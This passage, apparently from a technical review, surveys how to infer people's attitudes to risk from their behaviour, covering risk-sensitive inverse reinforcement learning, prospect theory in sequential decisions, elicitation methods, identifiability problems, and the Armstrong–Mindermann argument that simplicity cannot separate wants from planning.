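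Singh and colleagues' solution is to treat each product as a single unknown. Suppose two events have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and two features have weights of 0.6 and 0.4:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Event 2 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The row totals are the probabilities and the column totals are the weights. But the linear program doesn't require the table to be a table of products. It would also allow the entries 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.20, which have the same totals but aren't the products of any probabilities and weights. Singh and colleagues suggest checking how close each solution is to a true table of products and how well different solutions agree on the weights. In a simulation with 200 demonstrations, the estimated weights clustered near the true ones.

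This approach fails in some situations, however much data there is. This happens when a feature matters in only one event. For example, if a crash is possible only when the car ahead brakes, a heavier weight on crashes and a higher probability of braking explain the same behaviour.

### Planning several steps ahead

A driver behind an erratic car prepares for its next manoeuvre and then reacts to it. The learner sees only the reaction to the manoeuvre that happened. In their original method, Majumdar and colleagues inferred how the driver would have reacted to the other possible manoeuvres, and assumed that the driver looked only one manoeuvre ahead. If the driver looks two manoeuvres ahead, each of these missing reactions includes a further plan that the learner can't see, and the optimality conditions become too hard to solve.

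For such cases, Singh and colleagues replaced the half-spaces with maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed actions most probable. They first sorted each driver's steering and pedal inputs into a few typical trajectories. They then worked backwards from the end of the plan to calculate a risk-adjusted cost for each one. At every point where the car ahead might do something new, the calculation takes the worst expected cost over the envelope, in place of the ordinary average. The Boltzmann model turns the results into probabilities:

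P(trajectory) ∝ exp(−β × risk-adjusted cost)

The envelope in this version has flat sides that face in fixed directions. The fitting procedure moves each side in or out while adjusting the feature weights. For the driving study, Singh and colleagues used eight sides, which set an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each of four manoeuvres. Because the Boltzmann model allows for mistakes, one careless action no longer permanently distorts the estimate. However, the estimate is not guaranteed to contain the true envelope, and the earlier proof of convergence does not apply.

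### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

In Singh and colleagues' study, ten people drove in a commercial simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, that car did nothing, accelerated, braked or changed lanes, with the same probabilities as in the example above. The drivers knew the four manoeuvres but not the probabilities. After about a minute of practice, each drove for one minute to provide training data and another minute to provide test data.

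The risk-sensitive model competed with a risk-neutral one that also used the Boltzmann model, fitted its own feature weights and planned two manoeuvres ahead. Both had to predict the drivers' movements in 51 segments of the test drive. The table gives the average percentage by which the risk-sensitive model reduced the prediction error, starting with the driver for whom it most improved the predicted distance:

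| Driver | Distance to the car ahead | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| 9 | 18.6 | 17.1 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.4 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 12.7 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | −0.3 |

The mean reduction across the ten drivers is about 11 per cent on both measures. The models were about equally good at predicting sideways movement, which posed less risk.

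The new model improved predictions most for Driver 2, who stayed about six car lengths back. This driver's envelope put the probability of braking between roughly 0.5 and 0.85, although the actual probability was 0.3. When the cars came within four lengths of each other, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted, with a probability of about 0.89, that the driver would brake. The risk-neutral model's predictions were widely spread and favoured trajectories that closed the gap further.

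In four segments, however, the risk-neutral model did much better for the same driver. In one, the driver accelerated more than the risk-sensitive model predicted, and in another they slowed down more. In the other two, the model predicted braking about one manoeuvre too early. Singh and colleagues attribute these errors to overfitting and too little training data. They also point out that the cars were five or six lengths apart at the time, so little was at stake.

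Driver 4 followed at about three car lengths, and their envelope showed no clear bias. The two models performed about equally well for this driver, as they should for a risk-neutral person.

The most puzzling case is driver 5, whose envelope gave braking a very low probability and left a wide range for acceleration. Singh and colleagues describe the driver as averse to risk and ambiguity, because they often braked early to keep a safe distance. But the envelope is optimistic about braking, the event most likely to cause a collision. The choice of model also greatly changed what this driver seemed to want. The weight on the cost of falling behind was 0.23 in the risk-neutral model and 0.64 in the risk-sensitive one, while for driver 2 it hardly changed, at 0.56 and 0.52. The risk-sensitive model's better predictions alone don't show that its weights are closer to the truth.

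The study is good evidence that the risk-neutral model predicts cautious drivers poorly, but much weaker evidence about why. The risk-neutral model used the real probabilities, which the drivers could learn only from experience. A driver who believed that the other car braked half the time, and minimised expected cost on that belief, would look risk-sensitive in this comparison. A fairer comparison would have used a risk-neutral model with a single probability distribution fitted to each driver. The width of the envelope is supposed to distinguish doubt about the probabilities from a mistaken belief about them, but Singh and colleagues say that driver 2's envelope would probably narrow with more data.

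### Choosing what to observe

Many demonstrations add nothing to the half-space method's estimate, because they cut where earlier ones have already cut. A robot working near people often causes the events they have to react to, so it can choose more informative ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the costs of an action determine the direction of the cut it makes. For each event the robot could cause next, their program samples possible human responses and calculates the directions of the resulting cuts. The less these resemble the directions of earlier successful cuts, the more likely the robot is to cause that event.

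Chen and colleagues tried this on six randomly generated control problems with simulated people, running each 30 times. The predictions improved faster than with randomly chosen events, and the results varied less from run to run.

Chen and colleagues analysed a single session in which the car ahead acted at random. They did not test whether the method learns faster from real people. Drivers tend to change their style between sessions to do better, which makes a repeated comparison difficult. One participant kept a high speed for about four seconds while rapidly closing in on the car ahead, which implied that the participant thought that car was unlikely to brake. This moment set the main boundary of the participant's envelope. At that point, the method would have favoured acceleration (probability 0.42) over keeping speed (0.38) and braking (0.20).

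The approach also assumes that the person's envelope stays fixed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people adjust to what they observe. This adjustment is a particular problem for active learning, because a robot that changes how often it brakes to study a driver may also change how often the driver expects it to brake.

A program can go further and design the whole choice. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) describes such a program, intended for automated investment advice. It restricts the risk measure to weighted averages of CVaR at different levels. Such a measure never falls below the expected cost, so it could not describe an optimist like driver 5. The program starts with a finite list of candidates, each combining a risk measure with a cost function.

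Suppose a client must choose between a 40 per cent chance of losing $50 and a 10 per cent chance of losing $100. If the client compares average losses over the worst 40 per cent of cases, these are $50 and $25, so the client picks the second option. If the client averages over only the worst 10 per cent, the losses are $50 and $100, so the client picks the first. If the client is known to use one of these two rules, this single choice shows which one.

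Questions like this need at least three possible outcomes, which here are losing nothing, $50 and $100. If the client could only lose $100 or nothing, they would choose the smaller chance of losing $100 under any of these risk measures. Cheng and colleagues prove that, with three or more outcomes and some technical conditions, for any two different candidate risk measures there is a question that distinguishes them. They extend the result to long-run decisions with an unknown discount factor, if the program can change how actions lead to outcomes and can see the person's full plan each time.

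The program calculates each candidate's regret, which is how much worse the client's answer is than the best answer, as measured by that candidate. If the client in the example accepts the 10 per cent chance of losing $100, the candidate based on the worst 10 per cent of cases has a regret of $50 and the other has none. The program's confidence in a candidate is proportional to exp(−s × total regret), where s sets how quickly it rules candidates out. Even with random questions, this confidence eventually concentrates on the true candidate. In simulations, the program learned much faster when it chose questions on which the leading candidates differed strongly.

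The proofs assume that the list contains the truth and that the client always answers optimally. The second assumption is hard to accept for real clients, because Tversky and Kahneman's students valued the same gamble so inconsistently. Cheng and colleagues think the regret-based score might tolerate some errors, but leave this for later work.

### When the reward itself is uncertain

So far, the uncertainty has been about events, while each outcome had a fixed cost. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026; method from 2025) let the reward for the same action vary at random and infer its whole distribution. Ordinary IRL looks for a reward under which the demonstrator does at least as well on average as the program's own behaviour. Wu and colleagues use a stronger condition, called first-order stochastic dominance: for any threshold, the demonstrator should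 be no more likely than the program to end up with a total reward below it. When this holds, anyone who prefers more reward to less would choose the demonstrator's results, whatever their utility function.

During training, the program alternates between adjusting the reward distributions to reduce violations of the condition and improving its own behaviour according to a chosen risk measure. In the main experiments, this measure is the average over the worst 5 per cent of cases.

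Wu and colleagues tested their method on a small grid, where a simulated risk-averse agent could go to a goal with a reliable reward or to one whose reward varied. The agent chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. The method located both goals and detected the variation at the risky one, while a Bayesian method that matched only averages missed it. Wu and colleagues also trained simulated robots that faced occasional large penalties for unsafe movements. After ten demonstrations, the learned behaviour scored 3,469 on a running task and 886 on a hopping task, close to the demonstrators' 3,540 and 892. Plain copying scored 2,828 and 346.

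They also analysed 159 sequences of spontaneous behaviour in mice whose dopamine levels had been recorded. Dopamine is a brain chemical that carries reward-related signals. The average rewards that the method inferred from behaviour correlated only modestly with the dopamine measurements, at about 0.3, but here the researchers could compare the inferred rewards with an independent measurement.

Unlike the envelope methods, this one does not infer the demonstrator's attitude to risk. The researcher chooses the risk measure beforehand, and Wu and colleagues report that the exact choice matters little as long as it is not too far from the demonstrator's own. A related 2026 method by Lazzati and Metelli, which Wu and colleagues cite, imitates the demonstrator's whole distribution of total reward, but in its main form it assumes the reward is already known.

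In the grid experiment, the method attributed the agent's avoidance of the risky goal to variation in reward because its fixed risk measure assumed a cautious agent. That assumption was correct, but the avoidance alone could not have established it, since a risk-neutral agent would also have avoided the goal if the goal's average reward had been lower. Wu and colleagues leave learning the risk measure from demonstrations to future work.

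## How are loss aversion and reference points built into models of sequential decisions?

Prospect theory has a reference point, unlike coherent risk measures, but Tversky and Kahneman tested it on single gambles. For a sequence of decisions, the designer of a reward learner has to decide when the person adds up gains and losses, and what reference point the person measures them from.

Suppose someone wins $100 in the first round of a game and loses $60 in the second, having expected to make $50 overall. With the 1992 estimates, the value of the game depends on how they count:

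| What the person counts | Gain or loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Each round | +$100, then −$60 | 57.5 − 82.6 = −25.1 |
| The whole game, compared with zero | +$40 | 25.7 |
| The whole game, compared with the expected $50 | −$10 | −17.1 |

If this person happily plays again, a learner that counts gains and losses separately for each round will infer that they enjoy something about the game besides the money. The money alone explains the choice if the learner instead measures the total result of the whole game from zero.

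### Counting over the whole sequence

Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the expected total reward of a sequence with its CPT value. They knew of no earlier work that combined CPT with reinforcement learning. In their example, a simulated network of traffic lights, the reference point was the delay on the same route under lights with fixed timing, so a shorter delay counted as a gain and a longer one as a loss.

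Applying CPT to the total rules out the Bellman update. A total's decision weight depends on its rank among all the totals the sequence could have produced, so no step can be valued separately. Prashanth and colleagues therefore searched for a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trial and error. Their program simulates a policy many times, sorts the totals and weights each by its rank to estimate the policy's CPT value. It then tests two versions of the policy, one with all its settings shifted slightly in a random direction and one with them shifted in the opposite direction, and moves the settings towards the version that did better.

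In 100 test runs, the policy trained on CPT had higher CPT values than one trained without probability weighting, and both had higher values than one trained on average delay. This confirms that the search works, but not that drivers would prefer the resulting lights, because the researchers assumed the 1992 estimates applied to drivers and didn't ask any.

In *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, Lepel and Barakat (2024) made the search more efficient. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes actions more likely in proportion to the total reward that followed them. Lepel and Barakat replace that total with a measure of how much the CPT value would rise if the total became slightly more likely. In simulations, their method scaled better to larger grids than the random shifts did. But it requires the value and weighting functions as inputs, and they leave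 inferring these from people to future work.

They also point out that the best policy under CPT may need to depend on past winnings and to be random. With the 1992 estimates, a 50 per cent chance of $40 has a CPT value of 10.8, and a 10 per cent chance of $100 has a value of 10.7. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives a 5 per cent chance of $100 and a 25 per cent chance of $40, which has a value of 12.4. Under expected utility, a mixture is never worth more than the better of its parts. This complicates inference, because the Boltzmann model treats inconsistent choices as mistakes, while someone who maximised CPT over a whole sequence might vary their choices on purpose.

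### Plans that stop looking best

Under CPT, people may also abandon their plans. Suppose a draw gives someone a 25 per cent chance of being offered the familiar choice between a sure $100 and an 80 per cent chance of $130. Before the draw, planning to take the sure sum amounts to a 25 per cent chance of $100, with a CPT value of 16.7. Planning to gamble amounts to a 20 per cent chance of $130, with a value of 18.9, so they plan to gamble. But if they win the draw, they face the original choice, in which the sure $100 has the higher CPT value.

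Expected utility can't produce this reversal, because the draw multiplies the value of both plans by 0.25. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) traces the problem to probability weighting, which gives the same event different weights at different times.

The person may not actually change course. *Who Are I* (2021) cites Machina's 1989 observation that many discussions of such inconsistency rest on a hidden assumption that, at each point, people judge what remains of the sequence by the same rule they used at the start. Someone who sticks to the original plan would gamble. Two people with the same wants and the same CPT parameters could therefore act differently, and a learner with the wrong assumption about commitment would misread at least one of them.

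### Comparing each step with what the person expected

Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the difficulties of whole-sequence CPT by measuring gains and losses against the person's current expectation. They started from Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. After every step, it calculates a prediction error:

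prediction error = reward + discount factor × value of the best next action − current estimate

Ordinary Q-learning adds a fraction of this error, set by the learning rate, to the estimate. Shen and colleagues first pass the error through a value function v:

new estimate = current estimate + learning rate × v(prediction error)

Suppose the current estimate is 50, the best next action is worth 40 and the discount factor is 0.9. A reward of 24 gives a prediction error of 24 + 36 − 50 = 10, and a reward of 4 gives −10. With the 1992 estimates, v(10) ≈ 7.6 and v(−10) ≈ −17.1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the positive error raises the estimate to 50.8 and the negative error lowers it to 48.3, while ordinary Q-learning would give 51 and 49. If the two rewards are equally likely and nothing else changes, the estimate settles at about 45.7 instead of 50.

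If v were applied to the reward instead, 24 and 4 would both count as gains, and loss aversion would have no effect. The prediction error also depends on which situation happens to come next, so transforming it changes the effective weight of each possible event. For instance, the estimate for an even chance of $100 or nothing settles at about $28, as if the chance of winning were 28 per cent. The person doesn't need to know any probabilities, so the method suits tasks that people learn by experience.

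However, these effective weights differ from those of CPT. With the same parameters, the value of a 5 per cent chance of $100 settles at about $1.40, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's students typically valued it at $14. Shen and colleagues could reproduce the overweighting of small chances, but only with a v that became steeper away from zero on both sides, whereas prospect theory's curve flattens. The 1992 estimates describe outcomes, not prediction errors, so they should not be copied directly into this update.

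Shen and colleagues' rule also fails to capture a central finding of prospect theory, that people tend to play safe with gains and gamble with losses. Lepel and Barakat gave their program a choice between a sure 2 and an even chance of 5 or 0, and then the same choice with the signs reversed. With one set of parameters, it learned to take the sure gain but gamble on the loss. Shen and colleagues' rule can't do both once its estimates have settled, because its reference point is expectation, not the status quo. The second gamble is the first with 5 subtracted from each outcome, which lowers the settled estimate by 5. If the gamble is worth less than 2 in the first choice, it is therefore worth less than −3 in the second, and the sure −2 still looks better.

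Other recent models keep CPT's own weights. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) takes the CPT value of all possible results of each step instead of their average, which requires knowing the probabilities of those results. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), simulated players of repeated games estimate payoffs by Q-learning and apply CPT only when choosing an action.

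### Thirty people playing the stock market

Shen and colleagues tested their rule on 30 young adults, who played 80 rounds of an investment game with three decisions per round. For each decision, they put between 0 and 3 euros into a fictional stock. The amount determined how much they could win or lose and which market they would face next. Consistently high investments led through the best markets, with an expected gain of 90 per round but also the largest swings. Consistently low investments led to an average loss of 9.75.

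Seventeen people mostly followed the best path, six mostly followed the worst, and seven had no clear preference. The researchers compared the models using a score that favours close fit and penalises extra parameters. Transforming the prediction error improved the score by 500 points over ordinary Q-learning, while transforming only the reward improved it by 23. For most people, the fitted curve flattened for larger errors, both positive and negative, as in prospect theory.

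This is good evidence that it's better to apply the curve to the prediction error than to the reward, at least in this game. The model's values also correlated with activity in several brain regions, including the striatum, while ordinary Q-learning's values did not. But the researchers treated the money as the reward, so the study can't show whether the rule helps a learner find out what people want.

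### Fitting the curve to observed actions

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, turned the rule into a method of inference. They first changed the value function slightly. When α is below 1, prospect theory's curve is infinitely steep at the reference point, so the updates settle only at very low learning rates. Adding a small constant ε keeps the slope finite. With a single exponent, and gains as the unit of scale, their function for a prediction error y is

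v(y) = (y + ε)^α − ε^α for y ≥ 0

v(y) = −λ × ((ε − y)^α − ε^α) for y < 0

The full version allows a different scale and exponent on each side. With ε = 0.01, the updates in the example above are the same to one decimal place.

To fit the parameters to a record of someone's actions, the program repeats these steps:

1. Guess the parameters and update the value estimates until they settle. The average of v(prediction error) is then zero for every action in every situation.
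2. Turn the estimates into choice probabilities with the Boltzmann model and calculate how probable the observed actions are.
3. Work out how each estimate would change if a parameter changed.
4. Move the parameters in the direction that makes the observed actions more probable.

The third step is the hard one, because the estimates depend on each other. Ratliff and Mazumdar use the fact that the average in the first step has to stay at zero when a parameter changes. For λ, this gives

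average of [∂v/∂λ + v′ × (discount factor × change in next value − change in current value)] = 0

Here ∂v/∂λ is the direct effect of λ on v, v′ is the slope of v at the prediction error, and the changes in value are per unit of λ. The program solves this equation by repeated updating, the same way it finds the values. Each new guess at the parameters requires solving the whole planning problem again, which takes a lot of computation when there are many situations. The search can also end at parameters that are only locally best, so Ratliff and Mazumdar started it from several random points.

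Their first test used a grid in which simulated agents moved in the intended direction with probability 0.93. They collected 1,000 paths from each of several agents, whose attitudes ranged from risk-seeking to strongly loss-averse, and measured how far the fitted choice probabilities were from the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance was 0.010 to 0.013 with the modified function and 0.015 to 0.047 with the original.

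They also fitted an exponential curve, which has no loss aversion, to 10,000 paths from a loss-averse agent. The distance rose to 0.054, compared with 0.015 for the correct type of curve, but the fitted agent's most likely path was still right. Close agreement in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the fitted curve has the right form.

The second test used prices and travel times from Uber, the ride-hailing company, for one route in Washington at five in the morning. A passenger could accept the current price or wait, and had to take the ride at the final step. The data determined how prices moved and how long trips took, but Ratliff and Mazumdar simulated the passengers and chose the formula for how much a passenger wanted the ride. For three types of simulated passenger, the fitted probability of taking the ride was off by about one percentage point on average. Because the passengers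 were simulated, the test doesn't show how loss-averse real Uber customers are.

In both tests, the program knew the rewards and inferred only the curve. The method can therefore estimate someone's attitude to risk when we already know what they want, which is the reverse of the usual problem. It also fixes the form of the curve in advance, and Ratliff and Mazumdar claim to capture probability weighting only for choices with two possible events.

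Tung and colleagues do infer the reward. They subtract a reference point from the reward of each possible outcome, apply CPT, and fit the reward to choices between pairs of robot behaviours. But each behaviour is a single gamble over outcomes, so the model doesn't need to include how people revise their plans along the way. The choices also come from simulated users.

### Caution that comes from good planning

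Even a correct estimate of how strongly someone avoids losses may not show that they are biased. For example, suppose a trader has $100 left, will go out of business at zero, and can otherwise expect to earn another $500. An even bet to win $120 or lose $100 has an expected gain of $10, but it also puts the $500 at risk, so a risk-neutral trader should refuse. A learner that considered only the bet would infer from the refusal that the trader weighs losses at least 1.2 times as much as gains.

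*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) studies this effect in 495 simulated settings, in which unbiased agents maximise expected reward but must avoid a catastrophic state. When resources tend to grow, the agents play safe near the catastrophe, even if the risky action has a higher immediate expected value. When resources tend to shrink, they gamble. This pattern resembles prospect theory's caution with gains and gambling with losses, but it comes entirely from what the agents stand to lose later. Ratliff and Mazumdar's method could allow for such caution, because it involves planning ahead, but only if the model of the environment includes the danger the person is avoiding.

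## Can tastes, distorted probabilities and reward be told apart?

Suppose someone finds a 50 per cent chance of $100 exactly as good as $35.36 for sure. Perhaps extra money matters less and less to them. If they treat probabilities correctly and value $x at x^α, with α = 2/3, their certainty equivalent is

$100 × 0.5^(1/α) = $100 × 0.5^1.5 = $35.36

Or perhaps they value every dollar equally but give an even chance too little weight. In the CPT weighting formula with γ = 0.5, the weight is

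w(0.5) = 0.5^0.5 / (0.5^0.5 + 0.5^0.5)^2 = 0.3536

and the certainty equivalent is again $35.36. Changing the prize doesn't help, because both explanations give $70.71 for an even chance of $200. Changing the probability does. For a 10 per cent chance of $100, the curved utility predicts $3.16 and the distorted probability predicts $19.76.

However, this test relies on CPT's particular weighting formula. Someone who values every dollar equally and gives each probability p the weight p^1.5 would value every gamble of this kind the same way as someone with the curved utility. In general, if utility is x^α, a chance p of winning x and otherwise nothing has a certainty equivalent of x × w(p)^(1/α). Choices among such gambles reveal only w(p)^(1/α), so a different weighting curve can offset any change in α.

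Gambles with two prizes avoid this problem. For an even chance of $200 or $100, the person with the curved utility would want $147.15, while the person who underweights the even chance would want $100 + 0.3536 × $100 = $135.36.

### Questions in which the weights cancel out

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, designed a series of questions that reveals the utility curve whatever the weighting curve looks like. Their trade-off method works like this:

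1. Offer the person an even chance of $100 or $25, or an even chance of $x or $9. Raise x until they find the two gambles equally good. Say this happens at $169.
2. Replace the $100 with $169 and ask again. The person now needs x to be $256.
3. Replace the $169 with $256. The person now needs $361.

Let w be the weight of the larger prize, which leaves 1 − w for the smaller one. The answer of $169 implies that

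w × [u(169) − u(100)] = (1 − w) × [u(25) − u(9)]

The answer of $256 gives the same equation except that the left-hand brackets contain u(256) − u(169). The two steps in utility must therefore be equal for any w. The steps in dollars are 69, 87 and 105, so each equal step in utility takes more money than the last, and the curve flattens.

These answers fit u = √x with w = 0.4. If the same person had given an even chance its proper weight of 0.5, they would have answered $144, $196 and $256, and the square-root curve would still have fitted.

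*Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions* (Abdellaoui, 2000) added a stage that measures the weights. In the example, $256 lies two-thirds of the way from $100 to $361 in utility. The experimenter offers a choice between $256 for sure and a gamble that pays $361 with probability p and $100 otherwise. If the person is indifferent when p is 0.9, then w(0.9) is 2/3. Neither stage assumes a formula for either curve. Abdellaoui found that utility typically flattened for larger gains and larger losses, and that people overweighted small probabilities and underweighted large ones. The median γ was about 0.60 for gains and 0.70 for losses, very close to the 1992 estimates.

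The method's main weakness is that each answer becomes part of the next question, so one careless answer distorts everything after it. Gonzalez and Wu (1999), in *On the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function*, avoided this by asking ten people for certainty equivalents of 165 separate gambles. They then alternated between fitting the values of the prizes and fitting the probability weights, holding one fixed while they fitted the other.

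The weighting curves had the familiar shape, but they differed between people in two ways. Some people distinguished poorly between middling probabilities, and some gave low weights to winning in general. CPT's formula represents both with a single parameter, γ, so a learner that uses it may attribute part of a person's general pessimism to the curvature of their utility function. Gonzalez and Wu's median α was 0.49, compared with 0.88 in 1992. Experiments can separate tastes from weights, but the estimates still depend on the questions asked and the formulas fitted.

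### Insurance choices

Few people will answer 165 questions for an assistant, so it matters whether ordinary decisions contain enough information. *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) studied the deductibles that 4,170 households chose for their car and home insurance. A deductible is the part of a claim that the household pays itself.

Suppose a household with a 2 per cent chance of a claim would pay up to $40 to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500. The expected saving is $10. A household that valued every dollar equally would pay $40 if it gave the 2 per cent chance a weight of 8 per cent, which is about what Barseghyan and colleagues estimated. They estimated a weight of about 16 per cent for a 10 per cent chance, so the same household would pay $80 if its chance of a claim were 10 per cent. If an exponential utility curve explained the $40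 instead, the household would pay about $160 at 10 per cent. In their data, claim rates and prices varied enough across households to tell such patterns apart, and distorted probabilities explained much of the households' caution.

But these choices don't show where the distortion comes from. A household may know that its risk is 2 per cent and still act as if it were 8 per cent, or it may believe that the risk is 8 per cent. Better information would correct the mistaken belief but might not change the weighting, so an assistant would have to know which was the cause.

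### Loss aversion or a steeper curve for losses?

Gambles with losses add the loss-aversion parameter λ, which is hard to separate from utility curvature. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*, simulated choices using known CPT parameters and tried to recover those parameters from the choices. When gains and losses could have different exponents, the estimates tended to be too low for λ and too high for the loss exponent.

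This happens because a steeper curve for losses can have much the same effect as a larger λ. With the 1992 estimates, losses of $50 and $100 have values of −70 and −130. A model with no loss aversion (λ = 1) and an exponent of 1.06 for losses gives −63 and −132. Noisy choices among such losses will hardly distinguish the two models. Losses of $10 would help, because their value is −17 in the first model and −11 in the second. Researchers often avoid the problem by requiring the same exponent for gains and losses, but then the estimate of λ depends on the two exponents really being equal.

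### How random errors can disguise caution

Most of these estimates also need a model of random error. The usual choice is to put the person's utilities into the Boltzmann formula, but Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, found a serious flaw in this combination. In their example, someone chooses between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and otherwise $1. Utility is x^α/α, where dividing by α keeps the curve rising when α is negative. The lower α is, the more risk-averse the person. With β = 1, the model gives these results:

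| α | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Probability of taking it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.90 | 87% |
| 0.5 | $2.80 | 25% |
| 0.25 | $1.93 | 22% |
| −1 | $1.11 | 33% |
| −4 | $1.03 | 44% |

As α falls, the gamble is worth less to the person. But once α is below about 0.25, the model predicts that they become more likely to take the gamble as α falls further. This is because the gap in utility between the two options narrows, and as it shrinks, the Boltzmann formula moves the probability of each choice towards 50%. The reversal happens at any fixed value of β.

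A learner that sees someone take the gamble a third of the time therefore can't tell whether α is −1 or about 0.68. The gamble is worth $1.11 to the person at the first value and $3.89 at the second. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the reversal occurs for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier and neither is better for everyone, if utility has this form or the other common form, exponential. The reversal can begin at ordinary levels of caution. For example, one choice in an earlier experiment was between an even chance of 3,850 or 100 and an even chance of 2,000 or 1,600. The model's probability of choosing the riskier gamble in that pair starts to rise once α falls below 0.71.

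The problem remains under CPT. One example is a choice between the sure $100 and an 80 per cent chance of $130, with β = 0.1 and the 1992 weighting curve. Lowering α from 0.88 to 0.5 reduces the gamble's certainty equivalent from $74 to $48, yet it also reduces the predicted probability of choosing the sure sum from 79 to 58 per cent. Kwon and colleagues' observation model combines CPT with the Boltzmann formula in this way, so its estimates of α and β should be interpreted cautiously.

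Apesteguia and Ballester solve this by putting the randomness into α instead of the utilities. In the $5 example, anyone with an α above about 0.81 prefers the gamble. If a person's α varies from one choice to the next, they take the gamble whenever it exceeds 0.81, which happens less and less often as their average α falls. Using data from 253 people and measuring risk aversion as 1 − α, they estimated risk aversion at 0.66 with noise in the utilities and 0.75 with noise in the parameter. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

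If one option is better at every value of α, their model gives the other zero probability, but people sometimes pick a plainly worse option by mistake. A learner may therefore need both kinds of noise.

The variation may not be a mistake at all. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with the methods economists use for the same purpose. The two fields have arrived at the same formula for choice probabilities, but the economists assume that people always choose what is best for them and that the researcher can't see all their reasons. Someone who takes a gamble one day and refuses it the next may have been careless, or may have had a bill to pay that the researcher didn't know about. The formula fits both explanations equally well, but the person chose against their own wants only in the first.

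### Splitting behaviour into wants and planning

Every method so far has assumed that people want money and that a particular theory roughly describes how they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner can infer from behaviour without such assumptions. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward are compatible with the evidence if together they produce the behaviour the learner observed.

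Suppose the learner knows exactly what someone would do in every situation, and that they always take a sure sum over a gamble. All of these explanations are compatible with this:

- They want money and are cautious about gambles.
- They want to have as little money as possible, and their planning is exactly backwards.
- They want nothing, and would behave in this way whatever their reward was.
- They are perfectly rational, and all they want is to perform the very actions they perform.

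Every possible reward is compatible with the behaviour, because the planner might produce that behaviour regardless of the reward. Whatever an assistant does, under some compatible reward it loses at least half as much as it could lose in the worst case.

People usually deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, and argue in three steps:

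1. Applying the planner to the reward produces the behaviour, and this takes very little code. So no compatible explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A few more lines of code turn the behaviour into a planner that ignores the reward, or into a reward for acting in exactly that way. These absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite.

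The argument assumes a programming language in which such basic operations are short. One could design a language that makes the sensible explanation the shortest, but its designer would already have to know which explanation is sensible.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of someone's anchoring, for example, would have to explain why an irrelevant number influences what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. When Slovic and Tversky asked people in 1974 which answers to Allais's problem were rational, opinions differed, and some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The learner therefore cannot treat a person's view of their own biases as a fixed standard.

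A learner can still infer wants from behaviour if somebody supplies further assumptions. Assuming that people generally prefer more money to less is enough to exclude the person whose planning is exactly backwards. The theorem shows that the learner can't get this assumption from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and point out that people must share many of them, since they often agree about what others want. The trade-off method also works because the experimenter assumes that people want money and that they weight prizes in the way CPT describes.

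A learner may not need to explain people's choices correctly if it will be used in situations like those it learned from. Rawat and Rust describe a system that inferred route preferences from 110 million trips on Google Maps and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. For recommending routes, it hardly matters whether drivers avoid a road because they dislike it or because they overestimate the traffic. It would matter if the system could tell drivers about the traffic, since only those who overestimate it would then have a reason to change their route.

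In practice, the hardest cases to settle are those in which two reasonable assumptions lead to different conclusions about what someone wants, as with the household that either overweights a 2 per cent risk or believes it to be 8 per cent. Absurd explanations cause less trouble because nobody believes them.

### Inferring utility when the reward is known

One way to make the problem manageable is to assume the reward is known and infer only the attitude to risk. Lazzati and Metelli do this, modelling the attitude to risk as a utility function of a person's total reward.

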